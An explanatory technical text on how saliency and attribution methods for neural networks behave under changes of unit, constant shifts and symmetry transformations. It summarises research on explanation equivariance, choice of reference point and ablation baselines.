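Suppose a developer multiplies feature xᵢ by c and divides its first-layer weights by c. The products stay the same, so the biases don't need to change. For a linear score, the two simplest saliency methods then give

gradient: wᵢ → wᵢ/c

gradient times input: wᵢxᵢ → (wᵢ/c)(cxᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ

The gradient changes but gradient times input does not, which is the reverse of what happens under a constant shift. The same holds for deep networks by the chain rule.

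In the two-pixel network ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), multiplying the first pixel by 4 and dividing its weight by 4 changes the input from (1, 0) to (4, 0) and the weights from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), but the output is still 1.

| Method | Original | After the shift (−1, −1) | After the change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
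| IG, zero reference point | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| IG, black reference point | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DTD, squared-weight rule | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |

IG with a black reference point gives the same scores in all three columns, as affine scale invariance requires. PatternAttribution's scores stay the same under a change of unit if the user re-estimates its patterns, because each pattern grows by the factor c while the weight shrinks by the same factor. Reusing the old patterns keeps the scores the same under a shift but changes them under a change of unit.

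The new gradient is still correct, because it gives the change in output per unit of the feature, and the unit is now smaller. But ranking features by their gradients makes sense only if their units are comparable. Pixels share a unit, so multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but a patient's height and blood pressure have no common unit.

The same contrast appears when researchers score a network's weights instead of its inputs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers components that are products of two factors. Multiplying one factor by c and dividing the other by c leaves the function unchanged but changes the gradient with respect to each factor. Under the paper's conditions, this rescaling can put any chosen set of components at the top of a ranking by gradient size. Pruning by that ranking could therefore remove different parts of the network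 depending on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its weight cancels the effect of the rescaling.

Outputs can have an arbitrary scale too. Suppose a network estimates an angle by producing two numbers (u, v), and only the direction of that vector matters. Multiplying both numbers by a positive factor c(x) that varies with the input doesn't change the angle, but the gradient of the first number becomes c∇u + u∇c. The second term comes from the variation in c, which has no effect on the angle. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) shows that this term disappears when the quantity being explained depends only on the decoded prediction, which here is the angle.

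### When the model ignores the change

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) studies models whose predictions don't change under a set of transformations G, so that f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G. One example is a network that classifies a heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal or abnormal, wherever the beat falls in the recording.

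Whether an explanation should change with the input depends on its type. If the network relies on a spike in the signal and the spike moves ten steps later, a saliency map should also move ten steps later, a property called equivariance. But a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction and a statement that a medical concept is present should both be invariant, meaning they stay the same.

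Writing A(x) for the explanation, their two scores are

Inv(A, x) = (1/|G|) Σ sim[A(gx), A(x)]

Equiv(A, x) = (1/|G|) Σ sim[A(gx), gA(x)]

where the sums run over all transformations g in G, and |G| is their number. For numerical explanations, sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A score of 1 therefore allows a change in overall size, which the constant-shift test does not.

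*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) has a stricter requirement, strong symmetry. Its example is f(x, y) = x + y. Swapping the features never changes the output, so they must receive equal scores at every input, even (3, 1). Gradient times input gives (3, 1) there and (1, 3) after a swap, so it is equivariant but not strongly symmetric. In the heartbeat network, any time step can move to any other without changing the output, so strong symmetry would always give every step the same score and make saliency maps useless.

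### The reference point has to match the transformation

The network ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) gives the same output when its two pixels are swapped, so their attributions should swap too. With a black reference point, they do, and IG gives (1, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the swapped input. With the reference point (½, 0), IG still gives (1, 0) for the first input but gives (−1, 2) for the second. The cosine similarity between (−1, 2) and the expected (0, 1) is 0.89. Averaging this with the similarity of 1 for the unswapped pixels gives an equivariance score of 0.95.

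The second reference point fails because swapping its pixels changes it. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that IG, gradient times input and methods that replace features one at a time are equivariant if the transformation only rearranges the features and leaves the reference point unchanged. For IG, rearranging the input then rearranges its difference from the reference point in the same way, along with the gradient at every step between them. A uniform reference image stays the same however it is moved or rotated, but a photograph usually doesn't.

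Whether the input is moved, rotated or shifted by a constant, the reference point must be transformed in the same way. A constant shift therefore changes the reference point. A black image stays the same when it is moved ten pixels to the left, so zero is a safe reference point for movements and rotations, even though it causes the failures under a constant shift. A blurred copy of the input does change when the input is moved, but it is still the right reference because it moves with the picture.

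The first condition excludes transformations that mix features. If f(x) = x₁² + x₂², rotating the point (1, 0) by 180° gives (−1, 0), which has the same output. Gradient times input gives the scores (2, 0) at both points, which violates equivariance because the scores should have rotated to (−2, 0). Yet it is reasonable for the first coordinate to keep the same score, so equivariance may be the wrong requirement for such transformations.

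In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (May 2026) proved a similar result for a variant of IG with a curved path. Their method uses the singular value decomposition to break the difference between the input and the reference point into simple patterns, and introduces the strongest patterns first. If quarter turns and reflections don't change the classifier's output, and the reference point is turned or reflected with the image, the saliency map turns or reflects in the same way. The published proof treats every such transformation as a reordering of the image's rows, but a quarter turn also exchanges rows and columns. The result still holds, since neither operation changes the strength of the patterns. Shuffling all the pixels at random would change their strength, and therefore the path.

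The path also stays the same, apart from scale, when every pixel in a colour channel is multiplied by the same factor, because the method treats each channel separately. The usual normalisation of photographs is therefore harmless, but multiplying each pixel by a different factor would alter the path.

Equivariance doesn't determine which reference point to use. Kim and colleagues compared a black image, a uniform image of the average colour and a blurred copy of the input, all of which meet the condition for quarter turns. On 500 ImageNet photographs, IG's insertion score minus its deletion score ranged from 0.156 with the black image to 0.304 with the blurred copy. The range for the spectral version was narrower, from 0.314 to 0.345.

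### The 2023 experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 explanation methods on seven datasets.

| Data | Change that should not matter | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG) | moving the signal in time | convolutional |
| Molecules (Mutagenicity) | renumbering the atoms | graph neural network |
| 3D objects as 1,000 points (ModelNet40) | listing the points in another order | Deep Set |
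| Film reviews (IMDb) | reordering the words | bag-of-words |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | moving the picture | convolutional |
| Photographs (CIFAR100, STL10) | quarter turns and reflections | residual network, only roughly invariant |

To make the convolutional networks exactly invariant, they padded each edge with values from the opposite edge and averaged the last convolutional layer over all positions. The heartbeat and clothing signals also wrapped around at the edges when they moved.

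The six saliency methods were IG, DeepLIFT, Gradient Shap, and three that remove, hide or shuffle features. On the exactly invariant networks, Gradient Shap and feature permutation, which shuffles features, consistently scored below 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the methods' random reference points. In five FashionMNIST examples chosen to show the failure, the cosine similarity between the Gradient Shap map and the correctly moved one was only 0.06 to 0.21. Some of this difference may be chance, because two runs of a randomised method on the same image also differ. Averaging over many random references should reduce the problem if the transformation leaves their distribution unchanged.

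Among the methods that rank training examples, those based on the network's loss were invariant, since the loss depends on the input only through the output. Those that compare activations inside the network were invariant only if the chosen layer was invariant too. The two concept-based methods had the same limitation.

The printed averages come from a further test, which used networks trained on STL10 and images from another collection, CINIC-10. IG scored 0.87, DeepLIFT 0.85 and Gradient Shap 0.81. Two loss-based methods, influence functions and TracIn, each scored 0.99. A method that compares activations scored 0.98 on one layer but 0.64 on an earlier layer that was not invariant.

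Crabbé and van der Schaar also checked whether their scores duplicate an existing measure, which records the largest change in an explanation under tiny changes to the input. On the ECG data, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.23 to −0.62 depending on the method. Explanations that are stable under tiny changes therefore tend to be more equivariant, but neither measure can replace the other.

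### Nearly invariant networks

IG's zero reference point meets the condition, yet IG scored 0.87. This may be because the photograph networks were only roughly invariant, and two functions with almost equal values can have very different slopes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10. Crabbé and van der Schaar observed something similar during training, when one network's predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. A saliency method that accurately reflects those gradients will get a low score.

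Exact invariance is unusual in ordinary image classifiers. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) points out that the standard pooling layers in these classifiers do not guarantee the same output when an object moves. The constant-shift test avoids this problem because its two networks produce identical outputs on corresponding inputs.

When the explanation changes because the model has switched to other evidence, the remedy is to change the model. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for the image regions that best support a prediction, then train the network to rely on the corresponding regions after a transformation such as a flip. On a vision transformer, a measure of the overlap between the attributed regions before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, which is still low. Accuracy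 fell from 93.60% to 93.32%.

### Averaging over transformations

An explanation that should be invariant but isn't can be repaired by averaging it over all the transformations:

A_avg(x) = (1/|G|) Σ A(gx)

Averaging the explanations of x over all the transformations gives an invariant explanation, because transforming x first only changes the order of the terms. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this averaging on concept-based methods, using ECG and FashionMNIST data. Invariance rose steadily with the number of transformations and became perfect when they used all of them. They still prefer methods that are invariant by design.

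Averaging saliency maps requires undoing each transformation first, which gives (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹A(gx). Otherwise the average would mix attributions for different pixels. In the two-pixel example with the reference point (½, 0), the attributions are (1, 0) and, after undoing the swap, (2, −1). Their average is (1.5, −0.5). The swapped input now gets (−0.5, 1.5), so the method has become equivariant. But this average is the same as averaging IG's attributions with the reference points (½, 0) and (0, ½), so the repair has changed what the input is compared with. Neither 1.5 nor −0.5 matches the corresponding value in the (1, 0) obtained with black.

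*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of averaging to vision transformers. These networks divide an image into square patches, which often leave a grid in the saliency maps. DAVE rotates the image by up to 20° either way, adds a little noise, computes a modified gradient and rotates it back, then averages 50 such results. On one transformer, DeiT-III, the highest-scoring location fell on the correct object 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. The result is only approximately equivariant because the rotations cover a limited range, so turning the image by 10° changes which rotations enter the average. DAVE also multiplies the averaged gradient by the input at the end, so it would still fail the constant-shift test.

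### Constant offsets in hidden layers

A constant shift can also occur inside a network. If a hidden neuron's activation increases by k for every input, the next layer can cancel the change by subtracting k times the connecting weight from its bias. Zero is therefore as arbitrary a reference point for many activations as it is for pixels.

This matters for ablation, in which researchers replace one component's output and measure the effect on the network. Suppose an activation is 100 for one input and 102 for another, and the next layer subtracts 100, giving 0 and 2. Replacing the activation with zero then gives −100, while replacing it with its average gives 1. If a developer moves the subtraction into the component's own bias, the activations become 0 and 2, and the same two ablations give 0 and 1. Only the average gives the same result as before. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*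 (2024) also describes replacing an activation with an optimised constant, which would shift with the offset too.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) ablates components by replacing their outputs with averages, because a component may contribute little more than a constant. Doing this in the first layer raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was more disruptive than average ablation, so the extracted model had to keep more components to maintain its performance.

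Replacing values with their average has much the same effect as replacing them with zero when the average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests this for weights rather than activations. Replacing damaged weights with the average of the whole matrix, which was tiny compared with the weights, had almost the same effect as setting them to zero. Using a separate average for each row or column changed the generated text more.
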